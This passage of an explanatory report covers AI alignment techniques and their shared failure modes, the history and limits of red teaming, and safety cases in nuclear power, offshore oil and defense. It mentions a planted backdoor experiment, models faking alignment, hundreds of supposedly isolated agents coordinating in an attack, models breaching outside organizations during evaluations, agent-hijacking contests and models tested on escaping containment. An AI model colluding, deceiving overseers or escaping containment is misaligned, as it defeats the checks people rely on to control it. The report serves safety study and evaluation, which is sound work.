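| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another model rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides, and a judge picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
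| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal patterns linked to traits such as dishonesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains them on the combined result | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit current training methods, but all three may fail under the same five conditions. Adding AI feedback to human feedback therefore gives a developer no protection against any of them. Adding representation engineering instead would protect against three, but not against models that pretend to be aligned or good behavior that does not carry over.

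Debate and representation engineering complement each other well. In Dung and Mai's analysis, the only failure mode the two techniques clearly share is that good behavior in training may not carry over. Every technique except Scientist AI has this weakness, so Dung and Mai consider it one of the most pressing subjects for alignment research. They also recommend Scientist AI and iterated amplification, but they expect private companies to avoid both because of their cost and suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them.

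Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures differ from those of existing ones. Suppose a developer has a safeguard that fails one time in 100. Adding a second safeguard that is equally reliable but shares half its failures with the first would reduce the combined failure rate to about one in 200. Adding an independent safeguard that fails one time in ten would instead reduce it to one in 1,000. The independent safeguard is therefore the better addition, even though it fails ten times as often on its own.

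Dung and Mai mark each technique as vulnerable or not, without estimating how likely the condition is or how often the technique would fail in it, so the study cannot show how often techniques would fail together. Two vulnerable techniques could fail on different occasions, but a shared condition can still make joint failure much more likely than it would be if the failures were fully independent. Suppose models pretend to be aligned in one project out of ten, and each of two techniques fails in half of those projects and in no others. Each technique then fails 5 percent of the time, and full independence would imply a joint failure rate of 0.25 percent. If the techniques fail independently only once the condition is present, the joint rate is 2.5 percent (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), ten times as high.

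Some of Dung and Mai's judgments are also inconsistent. Their table shows no problem with deception or collusion for iterated amplification, but they warn in the text that it may be prone to both. They rate very large or sudden advances in ability as an unclear risk for Scientist AI in the table, but call this a failure mode in the text. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and the case for it is weaker. As far as Dung and Mai knew, no one had used debate or iterated amplification to train a leading model either, so the most promising combinations may prove impractical.

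Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety evaluations and controls on how organizations use AI, which are among the main layers in company frameworks. The researchers expect these layers to be valuable because they work differently from alignment training. The study therefore supports a narrower worry, that several widely used training techniques may count as little more than one layer.

Some experimental evidence supports that worry. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who gave language models a hidden tendency to misbehave when a prompt contained a certain trigger. Three standard training methods, including human feedback and training on adversarial examples, failed to remove it, even when combined. The researchers planted the behavior, so the result doesn't show how often it would arise naturally.

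The containment failures of 2026 occurred in layers of protection outside the model's training. In its August investigation of the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating and that about 700 took part in the attack. A risk estimate that treated each agent as separately confined would have missed the possibility that hundreds could act together. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during evaluations. Errors in setting up those evaluations had undermined the containment, and better alignment training would not have corrected them. After any incident at a reactor, the IAEA advisers recommend looking for hidden weaknesses that could affect more than one level of protection.

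## Red teaming: testing by people who act as the adversary

Engineers who test their own safeguards may overlook a weakness that an outsider would try to exploit first. A red team is a group that plays the adversary to find such weaknesses, so that the organization can fix them before a real adversary finds them.

### War games and a Pentagon report

Armed forces practiced red teaming long before it had a name. In the summer of 1945, the British staged a mock air raid on a German air defense system they had captured intact in Denmark, to learn how well their electronic countermeasures had worked during the war. The test was artificial, since no German fighters took part and most of the operators were inexperienced, but the British learned a good deal from it. The example comes from the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by a committee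 that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

The term "red team" dates from the Cold War. By the 1960s, the US military was using it for groups that modeled the Soviet Union's behavior, while a "blue team" represented the United States (Feffer, Sinha et al., *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024).

The Defense Science Board used the term "red team" broadly, to cover groups that play an enemy or competitor, devil's advocates who criticize a plan, and advisers whose judgment is independent of the organization's usual processes. An organization sets up each of these to challenge its own thinking. The board was much stricter about when such a group is useful, because it found the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best".

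A red team needs independence, or it will start to guess what its sponsor wants to hear. It also needs access to people who can act on its findings, and a process that requires them to consider those findings in time. A team that plays an enemy has to think like that enemy rather than like its own side. The board also wanted the red team to stay in close contact with the people it was challenging, since without that contact it becomes just another outside critic.

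The board's best example is a Navy program that began in the early 1970s to find weaknesses the Soviet Union might exploit in American submarines carrying nuclear missiles. The team could see the details of the submarine program and was free to criticize it. The team reported to a senior official outside that program's management who could order corrections.

Other teams lacked one of these conditions. In a missile defense program, groups of about six young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees received no classified information about the American system. They used ordinary tools and commercial electronics to design ways to defeat it, and several of their devices worked in flight tests. The board could not tell whether their work had much effect on the program. In Millennium Challenge, a large military exercise in 2002, the organizers promised the commander playing the enemy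 some freedom to act as he chose. The board concluded that they arranged events to prevent this, which made the exercise "more demonstration than experiment".

### Testing an organization's response to an attack

In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organization can detect and respond to it, according to Khlaaf and Myers West. Suppose a bank hires a team to imitate a criminal gang. The team gets into the payment system on Monday and triggers an automatic alert on Tuesday, but nobody reads the alert until Friday. The bank learns about the flaw that let the team in, but the three-day delay may matter more because it would help any intruder who found another way in.

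People often confuse red teaming with three related kinds of test.

| Activity | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | Can a specialist break into this system? | Testers try to break into the infrastructure that protects a model's weights |
| Stress testing | How does the system behave with extreme or unusual inputs? | Engineers check whether spelling mistakes make a model unpredictable |
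| Capability evaluation | What could the model do without safeguards? | Google measures how close a model is to a critical capability level |
| Red teaming, in the security sense | Would this organization notice and stop a particular adversary? | A team imitates a state-backed hacking group that wants to steal the weights |

Red teaming is hardest to distinguish from penetration testing, since a red team may also break into systems. According to Feffer and colleagues, penetration testers start by looking for weaknesses in a system, while a red team starts with a model of the adversary and works out which weaknesses that adversary could use.

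The difference matters in cases like Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its biological-weapons filters, when the filter software was not running on contractors' platforms. A test of the software could have found nothing wrong, but a red team that imitated a malicious contractor would have had a good chance of discovering the gap on its first day.

### DEF CON 31

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). By July 2023, AI companies had included red teaming in their commitments to the White House. In August, the largest public red-teaming exercise so far took place at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.

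AI Village, SeedAI and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organized the event. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, and participants used them through a platform Scale AI built, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each contestant had 50 minutes and a list of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The tasks covered factual errors, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity.

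Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with the eight models. According to the organizers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful attempts were hard to distinguish from ordinary ways of writing a request, so people with no bad intentions could lead a model into a biased or false answer by accident. The organizers also reported that when users were aggressive, the models mostly matched the harmfulness of the request and did not push users toward more extreme views. In a few cases, a model calmed the conversation down.

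The exercise was much weaker as a measurement. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection, and the organizers did not label the conversations by company. Coverage was also thin, since 17,000 conversations spread evenly over eight models and 21 topics would give only about 100 for each combination. Even 100 conversations without a failure would rule out only failure rates above roughly 3 percent.

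News reports on the event gave different impressions of the models' safety. CyberScoop reported "wide gaps in the safety systems" of the models, while ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* described chatbots as "rather hard to trick". Both can be true, because a model that resists most attempts can still fail in many ways.

In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), an official of the White House science office wrote that the event had shown external red teaming could work for AI at scale, though he added that analysis of the results was still under way. The event had at least shown that thousands of people would take part, and it gave outsiders access to models that companies usually test in private.

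Measured against the Pentagon report, the DEF CON 31 exercise had more outsiders than most red teams but no particular adversary to imitate. It tested the models' answers but not whether the companies would notice an attack. Staff of Cohere and Google, which had both supplied models, helped write the final report. The report describes its analysis as independent, although it went to government, company and civil society partners for review before publication.

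The organizers of the 2024 exercise made it less of a contest. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), participants reported flaws in one model instead of looking for one-off requests that would produce bad answers from several models. *To Err is AI* (2024), a case study of the event, lists three criteria for a report: whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation.

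Judges at the 2024 event had to separate systematic flaws from single failures. One wrong answer about a medicine might be chance, but a model that gives wrong answers about it in a third of conversations has a flaw that its developer can measure, fix and retest. The documentation criterion was also an improvement, because it gave participants a stated standard for the model's behavior. Its weakness is that the developer writes the documentation and can leave less room for violations by promising less.

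### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mentioned red teaming eight times. It defined the term as organized testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the cooperation of AI developers. Its examples of flaws included discriminatory answers, unforeseen behavior and possible misuse.

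Red teaming can be rigorous even when the red team cooperates with the developer. The Defense Science Board wanted regular contact between red and blue teams, and the Navy's team could hardly have found subtle weaknesses without inside knowledge of the submarines. But the Navy's team was also independent, and a senior official could order changes. The order's definition required neither independence nor such an official. It mentioned dedicated teams using "adversarial methods", but it did not mention testing whether the developer would detect an attack.

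Feffer and colleagues list other questions that the definition left open, including which risks red teams should look for, who should take part besides developers, what resources they should have, and how they should report their findings. The order required federal agencies to develop guidelines for such tests, which could have answered some of these questions later.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended those instructions but did not cancel the promises companies had made in July 2023 or withdraw the voluntary guidance NIST had already published. NIST's July 2024 guidance on generative AI kept the controlled environment and the collaboration with developers, and added that red teams should stress-test safeguards.

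The government also kept using the term. NIST's AI testing center, CAISI, later worked with the British government's AI Security Institute, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers to analyze a public red-teaming competition. According to NIST, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents by making them serve an attacker instead of their user.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had published its own definition in the same month as the order. It described red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. Including threats to infrastructure brings the definition a little closer to cybersecurity. The Forum also conceded that there was "a lack of clarity" about the term.

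The EU's Code of Practice treats red teaming as one way to evaluate a model, alongside methods such as benchmarks and trials that measure how much a model helps people. This follows from the AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk. An advantage of the code's approach is that a company cannot easily present red teaming as a complete safety assessment. But like the American definitions, the code describes red teaming mainly as a test of the model. None of these descriptions includes an organization's ability to notice an attack, which is central in cybersecurity.

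### Two meanings in Google's framework

Google uses the term in both senses in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. One security level is meant to protect model weights from theft by insiders and by well-resourced outsiders who don't work for a state. Google lists "advanced red-teaming that simulates well-resourced adversaries" as a possible measure at this level. The simulated adversaries include advanced persistent threats, which are skilled hacking groups, often state-backed, that stay inside a network for a long time. A security specialist would recognize this as red teaming, although Google doesn't require it.

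Google mentions red teaming again when it explains how it tests the safeguards on deployed models. It uses both red teaming and automated evaluations to judge whether measures such as refusal training and monitoring are robust. Google pairs this testing with research on possible threats, but doesn't specify which attackers the red team should imitate or what resources the team should have. The framework's glossary defines early warning evaluations and safety cases but not red teaming.

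A reader who learns only that Google "red-teamed" a model cannot tell what the company did. It might have spent months imitating a foreign intelligence service, or it might have sent the model many difficult requests. Good results in one kind of test are weak evidence about the other, because a model can refuse every dangerous request while its weights are stored on a poorly protected server.

Google's safeguards against misalignment have to withstand an unusual adversary, the model itself, as well as outside attackers. OpenAI has gone further and had its strongest models try to break out of their own containment. The Pentagon's advisers warned that a red team may portray the enemy as thinking the way the team does. This could easily happen when people imitate an AI system. Having a model play the adversary avoids some of that problem, provided the model tries as hard in the exercise as it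 would in a real attempt.

### What early AI red teams did

Michael Feffer and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made the most detailed study of early AI red teaming. They examined six exercises, one at DEF CON 31 and five that companies ran on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. They also classified 104 research papers and analyzed public comments to NIST on the subject.

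The six exercises had little in common. Some had one round of testing and others had several. Most looked for "harmful" behavior in general rather than a specific danger, and the results depended heavily on who did the testing.

| Type of team | Time and access | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Paid crowd workers or visitors to an event | About 30 to 50 minutes per task, using the model as a customer would | Harms that take longer to provoke |
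| Selected experts | Six to seven months in two cases, sometimes with safeguards removed | Dangers outside the chosen experts' fields |
| Other language models | Limited mainly by computing power; usually needs full access to the model | Harms missing from the data used to train the automatic judge |

Testers with little time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, so a company could collect thousands of successful attacks and still know nothing about a danger that takes a specialist a week to explore.

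All six exercises uncovered problematic behavior, and Feffer and colleagues found that red teams had caught problems that more systematic methods seemed to miss. None of the exercises led a company to withhold the model. Developers proposed or made other changes, such as further training, but often published too few details for outsiders to judge whether the changes had worked. Examples of the harmful behavior are public for only three of the six exercises, including a full set of 38,961 attacks from one of them.

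The Air Force judged its own red team by whether the team's data changed a development plan or a purchase. By that standard, some of the AI exercises probably succeeded, because developers retrained their models. But an internal team may never recommend stopping a release, since its employer wants to sell the product. An outside team can recommend stopping one but usually can't enforce it. The Navy solved this problem by giving the decision to an official outside the program.

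Of the 104 research papers, by contrast, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that hardly anyone would defend, such as leaking private data. Developers' public responses to such papers were mostly muted. In one exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to make an attack that exposed its training data less likely to succeed. It did so only after the researchers published their findings, 90 days after telling the company.

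Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They still want companies to use red teaming. In one survey they cite, 98 percent of respondents agreed that developers of very advanced AI should commission external red teams before deployment. Despite this agreement, the comments to NIST suggest a good deal of confusion about red teaming, because even companies with experience of it asked the agency for a clearer definition and practical guidance.

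To make the work more rigorous, they propose a list of questions for red teams. Before testing begins, a team should state which threat it is examining, what level of risk is acceptable, and how it will judge success. It should also check whether its resources match those of a real adversary. Afterward, it should report what it spent and who is responsible for fixing the problems. Much of this repeats the Pentagon's advice of 2003, but the question about acceptable risk goes further and would give a red team a standard for judging its findings.

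Feffer and colleagues found their six cases through public reports and news stories, so they could not see what companies did in private, and all six concern models from 2023 or earlier. More recent work moves somewhat toward the security sense of red teaming. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's team describes its task as imitating real attacks on complete systems, which include the filters, data and tools around a model. This approach can expose weaknesses that a test of the model alone would miss.

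Some uses of the term have little to do with security. In late 2024, a Singaporean government agency and Humane Intelligence had more than 350 people in nine countries test four models for biased stereotypes, in English and regional languages. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) calls this exercise red teaming, although a person who receives a stereotyped answer is usually a customer, not an attacker. In July 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* still described the field as focused too narrowly on technical flaws in models and the products built on them.

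### The charge that AI red teaming is stress testing

Khlaaf and Myers West object to the term. In their view, AI developers use "red-teaming" for probing a model for harmful outputs and then adjusting its safeguards, which has little to do with the word's meaning in security. They think developers probably mean stress testing.

Khlaaf and Myers West also consider AI red teaming a poor form of stress testing, because testers rarely define how the system will be used. Suppose a tester gets a model to state the largest safe dose of a strong painkiller. That answer is correct in software for hospital pharmacists but could be dangerous in a chat service for teenagers. Without a defined use, the tester cannot say whether the model has failed. They compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a specific design against specific requirements and have no general test for vehicles.

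Their main concern is military use, where the objection is strongest. A commander who wants to use a model to help select targets needs evidence of how it performs that task, and a list of offensive answers the model no longer gives is close to irrelevant. They add that researchers have repeatedly found safeguards based on red teaming to be brittle.

One could reply that finding harmful outputs is useful whatever people call it. The six exercises support this, because each found behavior that the developers had reason to correct. Some outputs are also harmful in nearly any setting, such as a private person's medical records or detailed help with a biological weapon.

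The term's history also weakens the charge. The Pentagon's advisers counted devil's advocates and informal advisory boards as red teams, so even in defense the term covered much more than staged attacks. AI developers can reasonably use it for another kind of challenge, but they have a weaker claim to the trust that comes with it, which depends on an independent team, a realistic opponent and a decision maker who has to listen. Calling the work "adversarial testing of model outputs" would mislead fewer people without disadvantaging developers.

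### What a red team can establish

A red team can prove that a flaw exists with one successful attack. In the competition that NIST helped analyze, participants found at least one successful hijacking attack against each of the 13 models. That result alone does not show how often attacks succeed or how much harm they would do.

A red team cannot prove that no flaws remain. Suppose a model has a flaw that appears in one in 10,000 attempts, and a red team makes 1,000 attempts. The team has about a 90 percent chance of missing the flaw (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the public then makes a million similar attempts, the flaw will appear about 100 times. Since real attackers learn from their failures, the number would probably be higher.

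Developers can roughly estimate how many flaws red teaming missed by having two teams work separately. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with five in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so it may have found about a quarter of all flaws, which would put the total at about 60. Together the teams found 30 different flaws, so about 30 would remain undiscovered.

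That estimate would usually be too low. It assumes every flaw is equally easy to find, but as the six exercises showed, testers tend to concentrate on the easy ones. The two lists then overlap more than they should, and the teams appear to have found a larger share of the flaws than they have.

A failed attack is some evidence that a model's safeguards work, and the strength of that evidence depends on the effort behind the attack. A developer has some reason for confidence if experts with full access to the model spend six months looking for a way past its safeguards and find none, but very little if visitors to a convention find none in 50 minutes. Google allows for this reasoning when it suggests that test results may imply that attackers are "unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards". To check such a conclusion, or to use it as evidence in a safety case, an outsider would need to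 know who the testers were, how long they worked, what access they had and which dangers they did not examine.

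## What a safety case is in nuclear power, offshore oil and defense

In the invented reactor example, the operator's last step was to write a safety case, which the regulator could reject. British nuclear regulators were the first to use this approach. The offshore oil industry followed after a disaster, and the Ministry of Defence wrote what is now the most quoted definition of a safety case.

### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

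In October 1957, a reactor that made plutonium for weapons caught fire at Windscale in northwest England. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces Britain's nuclear inspectorate and its first nuclear licensing law, the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959, to that fire. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, when Parliament passed a second licensing act. But the 1959 act had already introduced site licences, so operators probably had to justify their plants to inspectors before 1965.

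*Licensing of PWR's in the United Kingdom* describes how the state electricity company prepared the safety case for a nuclear power station, and how inspectors reviewed it and asked for changes before they issued a licence. The inspectors published no detailed rulebook and judged the safety case against general principles, for example that the company must examine every possible sequence of faults. The company worried that inspectors would demand changes to half-built power stations. This worry led to a preliminary safety report, which the inspectors could read before construction began.

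In most other industries, safety meant following design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because the rules did not encourage a company to assess its whole system.

On July 6, 1988, an accident on Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea, killed 167 people and changed offshore oil. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and closed the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. Gas leaked out and exploded, breaking through walls that could withstand fire but not a blast. Two neighboring platforms kept pumping oil toward the fire. Many of the crew waited for orders in the accommodation block, which filled with smoke.

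Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before the accident, and Cullen found their inspections superficial. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case. He also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the energy ministry, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Regulations followed in 1992, and by late 1995 every platform needed a case that the regulator had accepted.

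The walls on Piper Alpha illustrate what changed. Under a rule that requires a wall to resist fire for an hour, the operator installs the wall and the inspector checks it, but neither has to consider whether an explosion might knock it down first. The new regime required the operator to show that workers could survive an accident long enough to escape. The operator could use stronger walls, a different layout or less gas on the platform, but had to consider explosions in any case.

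The operator also has to prove its case, whereas under fixed rules an inspector had to find a violation. An older guide by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses British reactors, recommends the adage "assume it's unsafe until proven safe". However, judging an argument takes much more skill than checking a wall against a fixed rule. Fixed rules also still apply, and a British nuclear operator must stay within legal limits on radiation and reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

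### The Ministry of Defence's definition

The Ministry of Defence sets safety requirements for its suppliers in Defence Standard 00-56. Feakins and colleagues quote the standard's definition of a safety case in full. The table splits the definition into phrases, with invented examples of work that would not meet them.

| Phrase | What the supplier must do | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| "a structured argument" | Explain how the conclusion follows from the facts | A folder of test reports |
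| "supported by a body of evidence" | Support the argument with tests, analysis or operating records | An expert's word that the design is sound |
| "compelling, comprehensible and valid" | Convince a skeptical reader with reasoning that is clear and correct | A diagram several yards long that nobody can follow |
| "a system is safe" | Argue about the result | Proof that the staff followed the procedures |
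| "for a given application" | State what the system is for | A case for a patrol aircraft that now also refuels in the air |
| "in a given operating environment" | State the conditions of use | A case that assumes cold seas, for an aircraft now flying over deserts |

"Compelling" and "valid" are separate requirements because a persuasive argument can be wrong. The last two phrases rule out a safety case for an aircraft in general. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that US aviation regulators likewise assess software only as part of a particular airplane.

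### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Engineers have to identify a hazard before they can argue that they have controlled it. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the system's surroundings, state what the system should do, look for hazards, and set safety requirements. They then check that those requirements cover every hazard, write the specification, verify that the finished system meets it, and complete the safety case.

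Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed at verification. They attribute failures to requirements that did not cover the hazards. Their example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

A safety case has three parts. A claim is a statement the operator must show to be true. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as test results, calculations or operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, including any assumptions. Engineers usually start with one broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. They also work upward from the evidence to see what it can support.

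The older ONR guide describes a common mistake that this structure can expose. Early in a document, the authors assume that two safety systems are too far apart for one fire to destroy both. Many pages later, they treat the assumption as a fact, although nobody has checked it.

A defeater is a reason to doubt an argument's claim, the quality of its evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want safety cases to be "indefeasible", meaning that no remaining doubt is serious enough to change the decision. ONR's inspectors do not insist on the term, but the older guide tells them to ask whether the operator has addressed counterclaims.

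The invented reactor's control rods are allowed to fail to drop at most once in 10,000 attempts. A small part of its safety case might read as follows.

- **Claim:** When instruments detect a dangerous condition, the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction, with no more than one failure in 10,000 attempts.
- **Argument:** Electromagnets hold the rods above the core. When the current stops, gravity pulls the rods in. Shutdown therefore depends only on the current stopping and the rods falling freely.
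- **First piece of evidence:** An analysis of the wiring shows that a broken wire or a power cut also stops the current, so these faults would shut the reactor down.
- **Second piece of evidence:** Operators of identical reactors have recorded 40,000 test drops without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is probably no higher than one in 13,000.
- **Defeater:** In every test, the rods fell through straight channels. A severe earthquake could bend the channels and jam the rods.

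The defeater is that the test results, even if correct, may not apply to an earthquake. To answer it, engineers build a full-size model of the core, bend its channels further than the worst expected earthquake would, and drop the rods 300 times without a failure. This supports a failure rate of at most one in 100 with bent channels. If one emergency in 1,000 involves such an earthquake, bent channels add at most one failure in 100,000 attempts. The total failure rate is then about one in 12,000, which is still within the claim.

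The result holds only while the channels stay as straight as the engineers assumed, so the operator adds a rule to measure them at each inspection and keep the reactor shut down if they have bent too far. If the rods had jammed in the model, the operator would have had to change the design or make a weaker safety claim.

British gas-cooled reactors have a version of this problem because their cores consist of graphite bricks that can crack with age. The older ONR guide includes a sample claim that a reactor is safe to restart "with the graphite in its current condition" and run for a set number of years.

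### From the first design to the cleared site

Operators start the safety case during design because changing a drawing costs much less than rebuilding a plant. Early evidence also shapes the design. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that a crash-free test flight is only a small part of the reason to trust it.

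The current guide for British inspectors, ONR's *Safety cases* (2026), describes how the argument develops over the life of a nuclear site.

| Stage | What the operator typically has to show |
|---|---|
| Early design | The main hazards are known, and a plant of this kind could be safe |
| Before construction | The detailed design meets the safety objectives |
| Before operation | The plant as built matches the design, and its safety systems work |
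| Operation | The plant stays safe through repairs, modifications and aging |
| After shutdown | The operator controls the remaining hazards |
| Decommissioning | Workers can dismantle the plant safely |
| Site clearance | The site meets the conditions for ending the licence |

An operator should have an adequate case for each stage before starting it. During operation, a change to the plant or a discovery about it can make part of the argument false, so the operator has to update the case. The operator also reviews the whole case periodically, and ONR would want a strong reason for an interval of more than ten years. In the review, the operator compares the plant with current standards as well as those in force when it was built.

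ONR expects the people who run and maintain the plant to help write the case, since they know how the plant works in practice. In the 2026 guide, ONR also asks operators to disclose any use of artificial intelligence in drafting the case or doing its safety analysis.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could get as hot as 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

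The Nimrod had a safety case, completed about a year and a half earlier. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out what had gone wrong. According to his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the ministry's own Nimrod team wrote the safety case, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

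Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful team would have identified the fire risk and that the crash would not have happened. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said that the safety case left 40 percent of the risks unresolved or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed XV230. It did not address the missing fire suppression, although fuel lines ran close to hot pipes. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, accuses BAE Systems of deliberately not telling its customer in 2004 how many hazards remained open.

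The people who flew and repaired the aircraft had no part in preparing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. According to ONR, people could consult the full case only on one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site. The ministry's team accepted the finished case during a slide presentation.

Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years. That record was weak evidence even without the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s. Suppose 30 aircraft had flown for 30 years without a fatal fire. By the 3/n rule, those 900 aircraft-years would rule out only rates above about one fire in 300 aircraft-years, so a fleet of that size could still have a fatal fire every ten years. The old leaks were an obvious defeater, but those involved were trying to confirm that the aircraft was safe.

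Haddon-Cave called a culture in which documents replace the work of finding and fixing hazards "paper safety". He listed a dozen typical faults of military safety cases. Consultants made the documents long partly to justify their invoices. Authors gave trivial and catastrophic hazards equal attention, described old aircraft as if they were new, and reached the conclusion the customer wanted. Auditors checked whether authors had followed the process but seldom asked whether the argument was any good.

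Many of these faults were already known. Lord Cullen also led the inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. Witnesses described railway safety cases that outside consultants had written to satisfy regulations, and auditors who checked the paperwork but not what happened on the tracks. In 2008, Tim Kelly of the University of York warned engineers about seven traps, including the "apologetic" safety case, whose writers admit that something does not work as intended and then explain why this is acceptable.

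Despite this, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and in 2017 he still called them invaluable. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short, and give frontline crews a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to remind people that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to a 2014 presentation by the new military regulator, the Military Aviation Authority.

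### Leveson's objection

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), which had circulated since 2011, compares them with other ways of certifying dangerous systems. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds. She argues that engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so and give less thought to how it might kill someone. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her critique echoes the main problems Haddon-Cave found.

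Leveson has also suggested that the bias spreads to regulators, who may adopt the outlook of the people presenting the evidence. Peter Ladkin, a computer safety specialist at Bielefeld University, disputed this on a mailing list for safety engineers. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), he asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs did not suffer badly from the same bias, when they too review evidence from people who want approval. Another post on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), adds that some companies present the same material for the same equipment under both systems, and reports seeing no systematic bias among safety case assessors. These are experienced people's impressions, and nobody in the exchange had measured the bias.

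Even supporters of safety cases take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider it credible, though they reject some other criticisms because those depend on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

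Defeaters partly address this problem, because they require engineers to look for reasons the system might be unsafe. But an author who wants approval can choose weak defeaters that are easy to answer, so it is better for someone else to look for them, ideally a person whose job is to find faults. Kelly similarly argued in 2008 that a safety case needs one person skilled at building the argument and another skilled at attacking it, and he thought the second was too often missing.

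Independent review can also fail. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but the Nimrod review found that QinetiQ's representatives, like the ministry's team, had been "lulled into a false sense of security". A reviewer who hears only the author's summary is likely to share the author's bias. QinetiQ would have been much more likely to spot the problem if it had gone through the list of open hazards itself or talked to the mechanics who repaired the leaks.

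Fixed rules have a similar weakness, since an inspector with a checklist may never consider a danger that is not on it. Piper Alpha's inspectors worked under such rules. Leveson's objection is a good reason to have somebody argue against a safety case, but it does not show that checklists are safer.

### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

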